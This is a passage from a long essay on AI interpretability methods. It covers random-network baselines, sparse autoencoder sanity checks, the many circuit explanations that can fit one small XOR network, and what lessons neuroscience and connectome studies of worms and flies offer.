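The salmon served as a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism the researchers are looking for. The usual null model in AI is a network with random weights. Leavitt and Morcos describe an early example in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised all of a network's weights and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no information about the network. They looked sensible because people naturally notice edges.

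*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration with BERT. The researchers randomised the model's weights, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and tested many directions in its activations for correlation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. As in the salmon study, the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they did not expect these correlations to survive a correction.

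They also trained a probe on the random model's activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove this kind of result, because a random network really does respond differently to different words. Suppose it turns "superb" into the activations (0.3, −1.2) and "awful" into (−0.9, 0.4). The network has learned nothing about either word, but a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that the first pattern goes with praise and the second with complaints.

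To find out what training has added, researchers can compare the trained network with many random ones. If they analyse B random networks in the same way, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, the value can still fall below 0.05. The researchers ran this test on three probes, with 100 random networks for each.

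| Information read by the probe | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, in BERT | All layers do much better | No layer is reliably better |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are reliably better |
| Location of a named place, in Pythia-160M | Far better, even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

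BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, but a probe can get similar information from a network that merely passes the words along. The trained BERT's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, so a more sensitive test might detect it.

The choice of null model matters too. For the third probe, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers kept more of it than the random ones did. Comparing trained with random layers therefore measures what the layers contribute and leaves out what the model learned in its embeddings.

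### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a common automatic method. A language model describes a feature based on passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict whether marked tokens in a passage activate the feature.

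In the smallest models, features from the random versions scored noticeably lower than those from the trained versions. In the largest model, the two sets of features had similar scores, and both scored far higher than a control in which every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared. A high score therefore doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

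Heap and colleagues also offer a defence of the autoencoders. A random network may preserve structure that is already in its input, in which case the features are real but come from the text. Suppose an input **x** is a combination of a few active features, so that **x** = D**z**, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most of the strengths in **z** are zero. A random layer that multiplies **x** by a matrix W produces

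W**x** = (WD)**z**

The same few features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can find them as easily as before. Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, but in simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with such a function still gave sparse activations and could make them sparser.

The features of trained and random models also differed in a way that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

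H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the random models, features usually responded to one or a few tokens, however deep the layer. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if those features represent more abstract properties. But high entropy isn't proof of abstraction, because features from the control with changing embeddings also had high entropy.

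In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In their main comparison, they trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B but kept each feature's direction within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones. Their automatic feature descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of changing one fact about a subject while preserving others.

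The restriction still lets training change the directions substantially. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance the autoencoder explained fell from 85% to 58% and the fact-editing score fell to around 0.6, so training the directions does help with these tasks.

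However, fixing them did not change how well the best single feature could identify a concept such as the sentiment of a review. Accuracy was 70% either way, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoders had 73,728 features, so some were likely to match almost any concept by chance, just as some of the salmon's voxels appeared active by chance.

### Systems with a known answer

A comparison with random networks can show that a score is uninformative, but to establish that a method finds the right answer, researchers need a system they already understand.

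Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They tested four types of autoencoder and gave each the correct number of features and the correct level of sparsity. In one version, every feature was equally common. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million.

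| Type of autoencoder | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features occurred equally often, BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features, yet it explained about two-thirds of the variance in the activations. When frequencies were unequal, all four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features except the most common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are correct. Rare features are the most likely to be missing, and these might include signs of unusual and dangerous behaviour.

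These results depend on the artificial data. In an easier test, Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders with enough features and a suitable sparsity penalty recovered the known features almost perfectly. Researchers don't know how many features a real model has or how sparse they are, so they can't easily tell which test is more relevant. Both tests also used activations built as sums of sparse features. If real models work differently, an autoencoder could pass both tests and still give a misleading description of a real model.

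Artificial activations don't come from a network's computation, so they can't test methods for finding mechanisms. Researchers can instead compile a written program into a network's weights, much as the plus-sign detector's weights came from a plan rather than from training. They can also train a network to follow a program's steps. Either way, they know which steps a correct explanation should contain.

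A method that fails on a network whose algorithm is known has a clear problem. Success is harder to interpret, because a compiled network may give each variable its own units and have no redundant parts, unlike most trained networks. A network trained to follow a program may be more like an ordinary trained network, but its training still pushes it towards an algorithm that a person could write down.

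In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), Lindsay and Bau argue that artificial networks would provide a much-needed test of neuroscientists' methods. Lindsay had earlier argued that not knowing how the network works can be an advantage. Researchers who already know the answer may find it partly because they know what to look for. If they test only on simple, hand-built systems, they may also develop methods that find only simple, familiar mechanisms. She recommends applying a method to an ordinary trained network, then running experiments to check the method's explanation. She also notes that researchers who study an artificial network can't blame a failed explanation on a part they didn't record, as neuroscientists sometimes do.

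Researchers can test whether a method misses or invents mechanisms by applying it to a known system, and whether it can discover something unexpected by applying it to an unknown one. But Lindsay's approach relies on the follow-up experiments to expose a wrong explanation, and several incompatible explanations may fit the results.

### Many explanations for one small network

An explanation is identifiable if the available observations and experiments single it out. This can fail even for a network that computes XOR, where the output is on if exactly one of the two inputs is on. The network could be using an algorithm that checks that at least one input is on but not both, or one that checks whether only the first is on or only the second is on.

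Suppose a network has the four on-or-off units needed for both algorithms. It adds the activations of the "either", "first only" and "second only" units, subtracts that of the "both" unit, and turns its output on if the total exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | Either | Both | First only | Second only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
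| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AI researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour without the rest. In this network, "either" and "both" form one such circuit, because their totals for the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 0. "First only" and "second only" form another, with the same totals. Six of the 16 possible sets of units compute XOR correctly. Researchers who prefer the smallest circuit would still have to choose between these two pairs, which are the same size but use different algorithms.

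Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, carried out this kind of search on small trained networks. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answer for every input.

They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A unit with activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows could be an "or" gate if 1 counts as on, but an "and" gate if only 2 does. They accepted an interpretation only if each gate's value followed from the gates before it. This ruled out many interpretations, but an average of 536 per circuit remained, 45,543 in total.

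Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could represent its intermediate steps. They checked each match with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. The researcher gives one step the value it has on a different input, in both the algorithm and the network, and checks that their outputs still agree. For example, if both inputs are off and the researcher changes "either" from 0 to 1, the first algorithm's output turns on, so the network's output should too. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

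The totals overstate the variety, because circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But the two algorithms do conflict, because they describe different intermediate calculations in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

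Large language models are far bigger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict how many explanations would fit one of their behaviours. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not apply to large language models, but say that anyone who believes it disappears at larger scales needs to show that it does.

More interventions can reduce the ambiguity. In the four-unit network, forcing "first only" on while both inputs are off raises the total to 1 and turns the output on. The circuit made of "either" and "both" doesn't contain that unit, so it wrongly predicts that the output will stay off. Similar tests of the other units rule out every circuit except the full set of four. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same point for a simpler network in which either of two units is enough.

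This test works because we already know which units to examine. In a large network, backup parts may become active only in certain contexts, so researchers may not know which interventions would expose them. The test also puts the network in a state it never enters on its own, with "first only" on and the first input off. As with activation patching, the result might depend on a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

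### Do explanations need to be unique?

Some philosophers of science argue that a phenomenon can have several correct explanations. One might describe a calculation's purpose, another its steps and a third the physical parts that carry it out. These are compatible because they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. The two XOR algorithms can't both be complete accounts of which intermediate steps produce the output.

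A more practical reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues used a similar argument to defend their patching method against the charge that it can activate unused pathways. Part of their defence was that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and change a model's behaviour.

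This is a good defence when the rival explanations lead to the same predictions about anything a researcher might want to do to the network, but the XOR explanations differ. Someone who believed that the network used only "either" and "both" would expect removing those units to stop it computing XOR, but the other pair would keep computing it. This mistake would matter if a researcher were trying to remove a dangerous behaviour.

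*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, which here would mean saying that either pair of units is sufficient. It adds that practical usefulness should also be tested against a null model, because a method can seem useful on a benchmark even if a random version would do as well.

### Predictions that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and should state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They show how to improve a hypothesis in four steps.

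| Hypothesis | Main weakness or strength |
|---|---|
| Selective units are the foundation of how networks function | Too vague for any result to refute |
| If selectivity is important, networks will contain selective units | Such units could exist without being important |
| If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective units will reduce accuracy | Tests a cause, but doesn't predict which inputs will suffer |
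| Ablating units selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity; if networks rely more on directions, removing a curve direction will do more damage | Makes a specific prediction and compares it with a rival |

Comparing an explanation with a rival is important because a wrong or incomplete explanation can make correct predictions. In the XOR network, the explanation based on "either" and "both" predicts that removing "both" will turn the output on when both inputs are on. It does, because the total rises from 0 to 1. The explanation based on the other two units wrongly predicts no change, so this experiment favors the first explanation. But removing "either" as well makes the network work perfectly again, much as a second lesion restored function in Sprague's cats. Neither explanation accounts for both results.

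A failed prediction can also mislead, because self-repair may hide the effect of ablating the curve units.

Explanations should also help people make predictions. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2017 experiment in which people tried to predict how a model would answer questions about images. Seeing saliency maps did not improve their predictions. A later study found only a small benefit for new images.

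Several of the 2026 studies described earlier use tests like these. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared trained networks with untrained ones, as did Dravid and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues tested their account of self-repair on new intervention strengths, and Lad and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons on new images.

Comparing results with random baselines does not seem to be standard practice, since Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* all still urge researchers to do it. The computation required is rarely a good reason to leave these baselines out when studying a finished model. Some null models, such as one that randomises a single block of layers, need no retraining and take about as much computation as running the model once.

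## Which differences between brains and artificial networks matter for these lessons?

The AI researcher Chris Olah argued in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. He listed six advantages of artificial networks, including complete recordings, known weights and simple ablation, and urged his field to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Each kind of access removes some of the obstacles neuroscientists face, but even full access isn't enough by itself. Jonas and Kording had most of the same advantages when they studied the microprocessor, and their methods still didn't explain how it worked.

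### Complete recordings and exact repetition

Neuroscientists record only some of the cells in most brains, and the cells they miss can change their conclusions. The silent neurons in the medial temporal lobe might be an example. AI researchers can record every unit in a network, so they don't have this problem.

Exact repetition removes random noise. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes on average for one stimulus and 10.5 for another, and the variance of each count equals its mean, which is roughly true of many neurons. An experimenter would need about 330 trials with each stimulus before the difference was twice its standard error. If a unit has activations of 10 and 10.5, one run with each input is enough. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but researchers can fix the random choices.)

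Repeating a run doesn't show that the result holds for other inputs. If the two inputs were photographs of a cat and a dog, the difference of 0.5 might come from the backgrounds.

Researchers with complete data still have to decide what to do with it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that researchers know an artificial network's connections, activity, learning rule and entire training experience. It asks what would count as understanding such a network, and how few measurements that understanding would require.

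### Millions of test inputs

Olah notes that researchers often record every unit's response to millions of images. They can therefore measure false alarms and rare responses that a neuroscientist would almost certainly miss.

Even millions of inputs cover very little of what a language model could receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but a data set can also lack a whole kind of meaningful text. This is why units in BERT seemed to encode different concepts in different data sets.

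### Known weights

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Olah points out that even a complete connectome wouldn't give the strength of each connection, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of the hermaphrodite worm *C. elegans* and their synapses, but according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, they can't use the map to predict how the whole nervous system produces behaviour.

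Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated a worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms and compared the responses with a simulation based on the wiring. Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly, but overall the simulation predicted response sizes less accurately than assuming the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of the connections to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

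One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, neural activity matched the wiring somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of these "wireless" connections and finds that they form a dense network of their own.

Models of the fruit fly have been more successful. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The wiring map and other data left only 734 unknown numbers, such as the strength of a single synapse, compared with more than a million without the map. The researchers set these numbers by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using recordings from flies.

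The researchers trained 50 versions of the model. Together, these correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and they identified the cells known to respond to the direction of motion. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted the light and dark preferences well, but not the responses to direction. To predict those, the researchers needed to know what the circuit was for as well as how it was connected.

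*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated most of the fly's brain, about 127,400 neurons, with a single adjustable number. The simulation predicted that activating 11 of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. In living flies, 10 of those 11 types did so, as did 4 of the other 95. The predictions were therefore 95% accurate, though predicting no extension for every type would have been 87% accurate. A control with shuffled connection strengths provides stronger evidence. Sugar-sensing neurons activated the relevant motor neuron in every simulation with the correct strengths, but in only one of 100 with shuffled ones. One cell type that the model missed appears to depend on neuropeptides, which the wiring map doesn't show.

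Researchers can also use wiring to predict how neurons respond before anyone has recorded from them. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicts that six fly cell types belong to a circuit for seeing form and respond to the orientation of a stimulus.

Producing realistic behaviour is weaker evidence than predicting activity. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body through an artificial network trained to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though no animal has this combination of brain and body. Several popular videos of simulated fly brains playing video games have a similar problem. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the videos whose source he could find don't show a full loop from sensation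 to movement.

A newer fly model has been better tested. According to the news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), the model links the fly's nervous system to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When researchers cued the simulated fly to turn, neurons that carry signals down from the brain showed patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the simulated fly walked forward made it turn.

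In an artificial network, every influence of one unit on another passes through weights that researchers can read. Unlike neuroscientists, they don't have to infer connection strengths or look for signals that travel outside the wiring. They can calculate what the network will do on any input, but that calculation is as complex as the network, so they still have to find a simpler explanation.

### Gradients

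Researchers can also calculate a network's gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight or activation would change the output. One backward pass computes all of them, whereas a neuroscientist would have to disturb each cell separately.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.5, and a later unit computes max(0, activation − 1) from it. The gradient is zero, but raising the activation to 3 would make the later unit output 2. A researcher who ranked units by gradient would miss the first unit.

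Gradients also let researchers create an image that strongly activates a unit, by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels. Olah argues that this helps separate causes from correlations, because features appear in the image only if they raise the activation. If only an eye appears, the unit probably detects eyes rather than whole dogs' heads. He acknowledges that the result also depends on constraints researchers add to make the images look natural. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which such images were only weakly connected to the computation they were supposed to explain.

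### Reversible changes without regrowth

An ablation leaves a network's weights unchanged, so the network doesn't recover over several days as the zebra finches did, and researchers can test thousands of combinations of lesions on it. They still have to account for self-repair within a single forward pass.

Researchers can also replace a part instead of removing it. Olah mentions work by Cammarata and colleagues, who rebuilt a large section of an image network from scratch and inserted it into the original. Replacement can be a demanding test of an explanation if researchers build the new part from that explanation. If they train the new part until the network works again, they may learn as little about the original as they learn about worms from the digital sphinx.

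Different laboratories can also study the same artificial network. Olah and his collaborators report that a certain unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars, and anyone with a copy of the network can check. A neuroscientist usually loses access to a neuron when the recording ends. But companies keep the weights of many of their strongest models private, so outside researchers often can't repeat the companies' experiments.

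### Training history and new copies

Researchers can save copies of a network throughout its training and see when a mechanism appears. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time and then suddenly handles new ones well. The network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens, which suggests that it has replaced many memorised answers with a general method.

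A mechanism can appear at the same time as an ability without causing it. Researchers can test this by changing the training, as Leavitt and Morcos did when they rewarded or penalised selectivity. Retraining from new random weights also shows which findings are specific to one run. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuits' algorithms stay fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different components carry them out.

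The main limit is computation. Retraining a large model takes about as much computation as training it the first time, so researchers make most of these comparisons on small models and hope that the results also hold for large ones.

### No anatomy to suggest the parts

Artificial networks are harder to study than brains in some ways, because a neuroscientist can start from visible structures and cell types, many of which are in much the same place in every healthy animal of a species. These divisions can be informative. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged their 64 cell types into three broad classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as those of models with random values.

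An artificial network has layers and attention heads, but the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two units along with all their connections, the network behaves the same. Unit 5 in one network therefore has no particular relation to unit 5 in another with the same design. Neurologists can compare patients with damage to the same region, but Dravid and colleagues had to match units across networks by their activations. Topo-Omni is an exception because its training gave neighbouring units similar functions.

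Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that brains might be easier to understand in some respects if they are strongly modular, approximately linear or very noisy. They don't claim to know whether this is so.

### A shared vector with no preferred axes

A neuron's axon leads to particular cells, so anatomists can trace a connection. In a transformer, any later layer can read what an earlier one adds to the residual stream, and whether two parts are directly connected depends on the directions in which one writes and the other reads. If a head writes (1, 2) to a stream with two entries and a later unit reads it with weights (2, −1), the effect is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Another unit with weights (1, 1) receives 3. Researchers can calculate this for any pair of parts, but nearly every pair in a real model has some small connection.

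Researchers also have to decide which directions in the residual stream to study. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Compiling usually discards the variable names. In the residual stream, researchers don't even know which directions are the variables, although they know the network's weights. They can use sparse autoencoders to find candidates, but different training runs can produce different ones.

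### Size

The fly brain has about 50 million synaptic connections, and a language model with 7 billion weights has about 140 times as many weights as the fly has connections. The human brain has far more connections than either, but neuroscientists don't have a complete wiring map of it.

Some networks are easier to study than their size suggests, because they use the same weights in many places. Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with 150 million neurons in human V1, so people can study every one. Transformers also reuse their weights for every token, but they have many more distinct units. The largest Pythia model in Dravid's comparison had 98,304. Examining each one for ten minutes would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

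### Training pressures unlike evolution's

Neuroscientists sometimes infer what a circuit does by asking how it would have helped an animal survive. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) warns that researchers can't easily transfer ideas about evolution and learning from animals to artificial systems. A language model that learns to predict text doesn't have to find food, save energy or keep its wiring short. The model may therefore lack mechanisms that are useful in a brain, and it may use shortcuts that no animal would need.

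AI developers know exactly what quantity training minimised, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues had to assume that their circuit's task was to detect motion. But this objective applies to the whole network. It doesn't specify what any particular unit contributes, or what the network will do in situations unlike its training.

### What is an explanation for?

How much these differences matter depends on what researchers want from an explanation. The British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in *Vision* (1982). The computational level describes what a system does and why, the algorithmic level describes the steps, and the implementation level describes the parts that carry them out. Vilas and colleagues add a level for the basic operations an algorithm uses, and apply the scheme to how a language model recalls facts.

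| Level | Cash register | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Add the prices, so that the total doesn't depend on their order | Given "France" and "capital", supply "Paris" |
| Algorithmic | Add the digits from right to left, carrying when necessary | Raise the scores of words linked to "France" and to "capital", then choose the highest |
| Basic operations | Add two digits | Detect a pattern and add the information linked to it |
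| Implementation | Cogs or transistors | MLP or attention layers |

For example, "France" might add 3 to the scores of both "Paris" and "wine", while "capital" adds 2 to "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" then has the highest score, 5. Ablation might show which layer matters for this answer without revealing any of these steps. Complete recordings help mostly at the implementation level, and researchers still need a hypothesis about the algorithm to know what to look for.

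Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short description of a trained network's algorithm always exists. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, although 255,168 games are possible. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. A network that recognises everyday objects must store many unrelated facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children or clowns often hold them. Yet fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording therefore think researchers may explain a network best by its objective, architecture and learning rule, and suggest that neuroscientists focus on how brains learn.

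Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at an intermediate level, as temperature and pressure describe a gas. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each neuron may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime's experience.

In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson (2021) responds that a theory that seems unintelligible now may become intelligible as researchers develop better tools and concepts. She also notes that scientists explain particular phenomena rather than whole objects. This weakens the argument from compression, because one behaviour of a network may have a short explanation even if the whole network doesn't.

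A description of the training also can't distinguish between two networks that the same training could produce, so someone who needs to know what one particular network does has to look inside it. Lappalainen's 50 models had the same wiring and the same task. In some, a cell type called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in flies, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The "downward" group's average error was only 0.4% higher than the "upward" group's.

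Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI systems are grown more than they are built, and that many worries about them come from not knowing how they work. Safety engineers often want to predict or correct a model's behaviour, and may not need a full account at every level to do so. A probe that reliably warns of deception would be useful even if nobody knew the algorithm behind the deception. But the probe might rely on a pattern that no longer accompanies deception in a new situation. Knowing the mechanism would help engineers judge when that might happen.

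### Proposals for borrowing from neuroscience

He et al. propose that neuroscience and AI interpretability both organise their methods by Marr's levels. Vilas et al. go further and argue that findings at each level should constrain the others. They say that many AI studies find a part that affects behaviour and treat finding it as an explanation, without describing what the part does. Neuroscientists made the same mistake with speech. They had long known which brain areas were involved, but they understood what those areas do better only after proposing the steps that speech processing requires.

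Vilas and colleagues also recommend severe tests, meaning tests that would probably reject a proposed mechanism if it were wrong.

In their November 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues offer five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement. The table applies them to the unit in Zhou's network that responded to beds.

| Principle | Question about the bed unit |
|---|---|
| Results depend on how researchers measure | Would another data set or measure of selectivity give the same label? |
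| The choice of what to study is a hypothesis | Does a direction across several units explain the behaviour better? |
| Containing information differs from using it | Do later layers use the unit's signal about beds? |
| Having an effect differs from having a role | Does the unit detect beds, or does it keep another part working normally? |
| Separate roles don't show how parts are organised | Which parts does it depend on, and can others replace it? |
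| Look for what stays the same | Does the same arrangement appear in other training runs and larger models? |

Researchers can answer the questions in any order and return to earlier ones. For example, if the unit differs between runs but the arrangement doesn't, they may have chosen the wrong thing to study at the start.

An obvious objection is that neuroscience hasn't explained the brain. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* reports that Grace Lindsay, who works in both neuroscience and AI, said at a 2023 workshop that neuroscience "is not delivering" and would probably gain most from a merger of the two fields. Vilas and colleagues themselves cite the criticism that large brain-mapping projects "overpromised and underdelivered".

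This objection is stronger against neuroscience's recommendations than against its warnings. Marr's levels have organised much research, but researchers can't use them to work out which algorithm to look for. The warnings come from cases where an inference gave the wrong answer, and those cases are evidence whether or not neuroscientists ever explain the brain. Some warnings, such as those about recovery after permanent damage, apply only to brains, so AI researchers have to check each one against how their networks work.

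### Experiments run by AI systems

An artificial network is software, so an AI system can run a whole experiment on it, from choosing the inputs to running the ablation and revising the hypothesis. With an animal, it can help design the experiment and analyse the data, but surgery and recording still take time. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* argues that, at worst, AI will probably be able to automate the steps a person takes to understand a network, cheaply enough for the largest models. People would then no longer need to spend eight years studying the units of one model.

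Even automated experiments can't test every combination of a model's components. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads, and at a tenth of a second each, testing them all would take about 14 hours. Testing every set of three would take 192 days, and there are more than 10²³ sets of ten. An AI system therefore has to choose which experiments to run. Vilas and colleagues point out that automatic methods also build in assumptions, such as whether to study units or directions.

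More tests also produce more false positives, as in the dead salmon study, and automated scores can mislead, as Heap and colleagues found. But an AI system can repeat its analysis on random networks, or on networks with a known mechanism, with little extra labour.

Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that a future AI system will understand some networks that people never will. Its explanation might be too long for people to follow, so they would have to judge whether it was right by testing its predictions.
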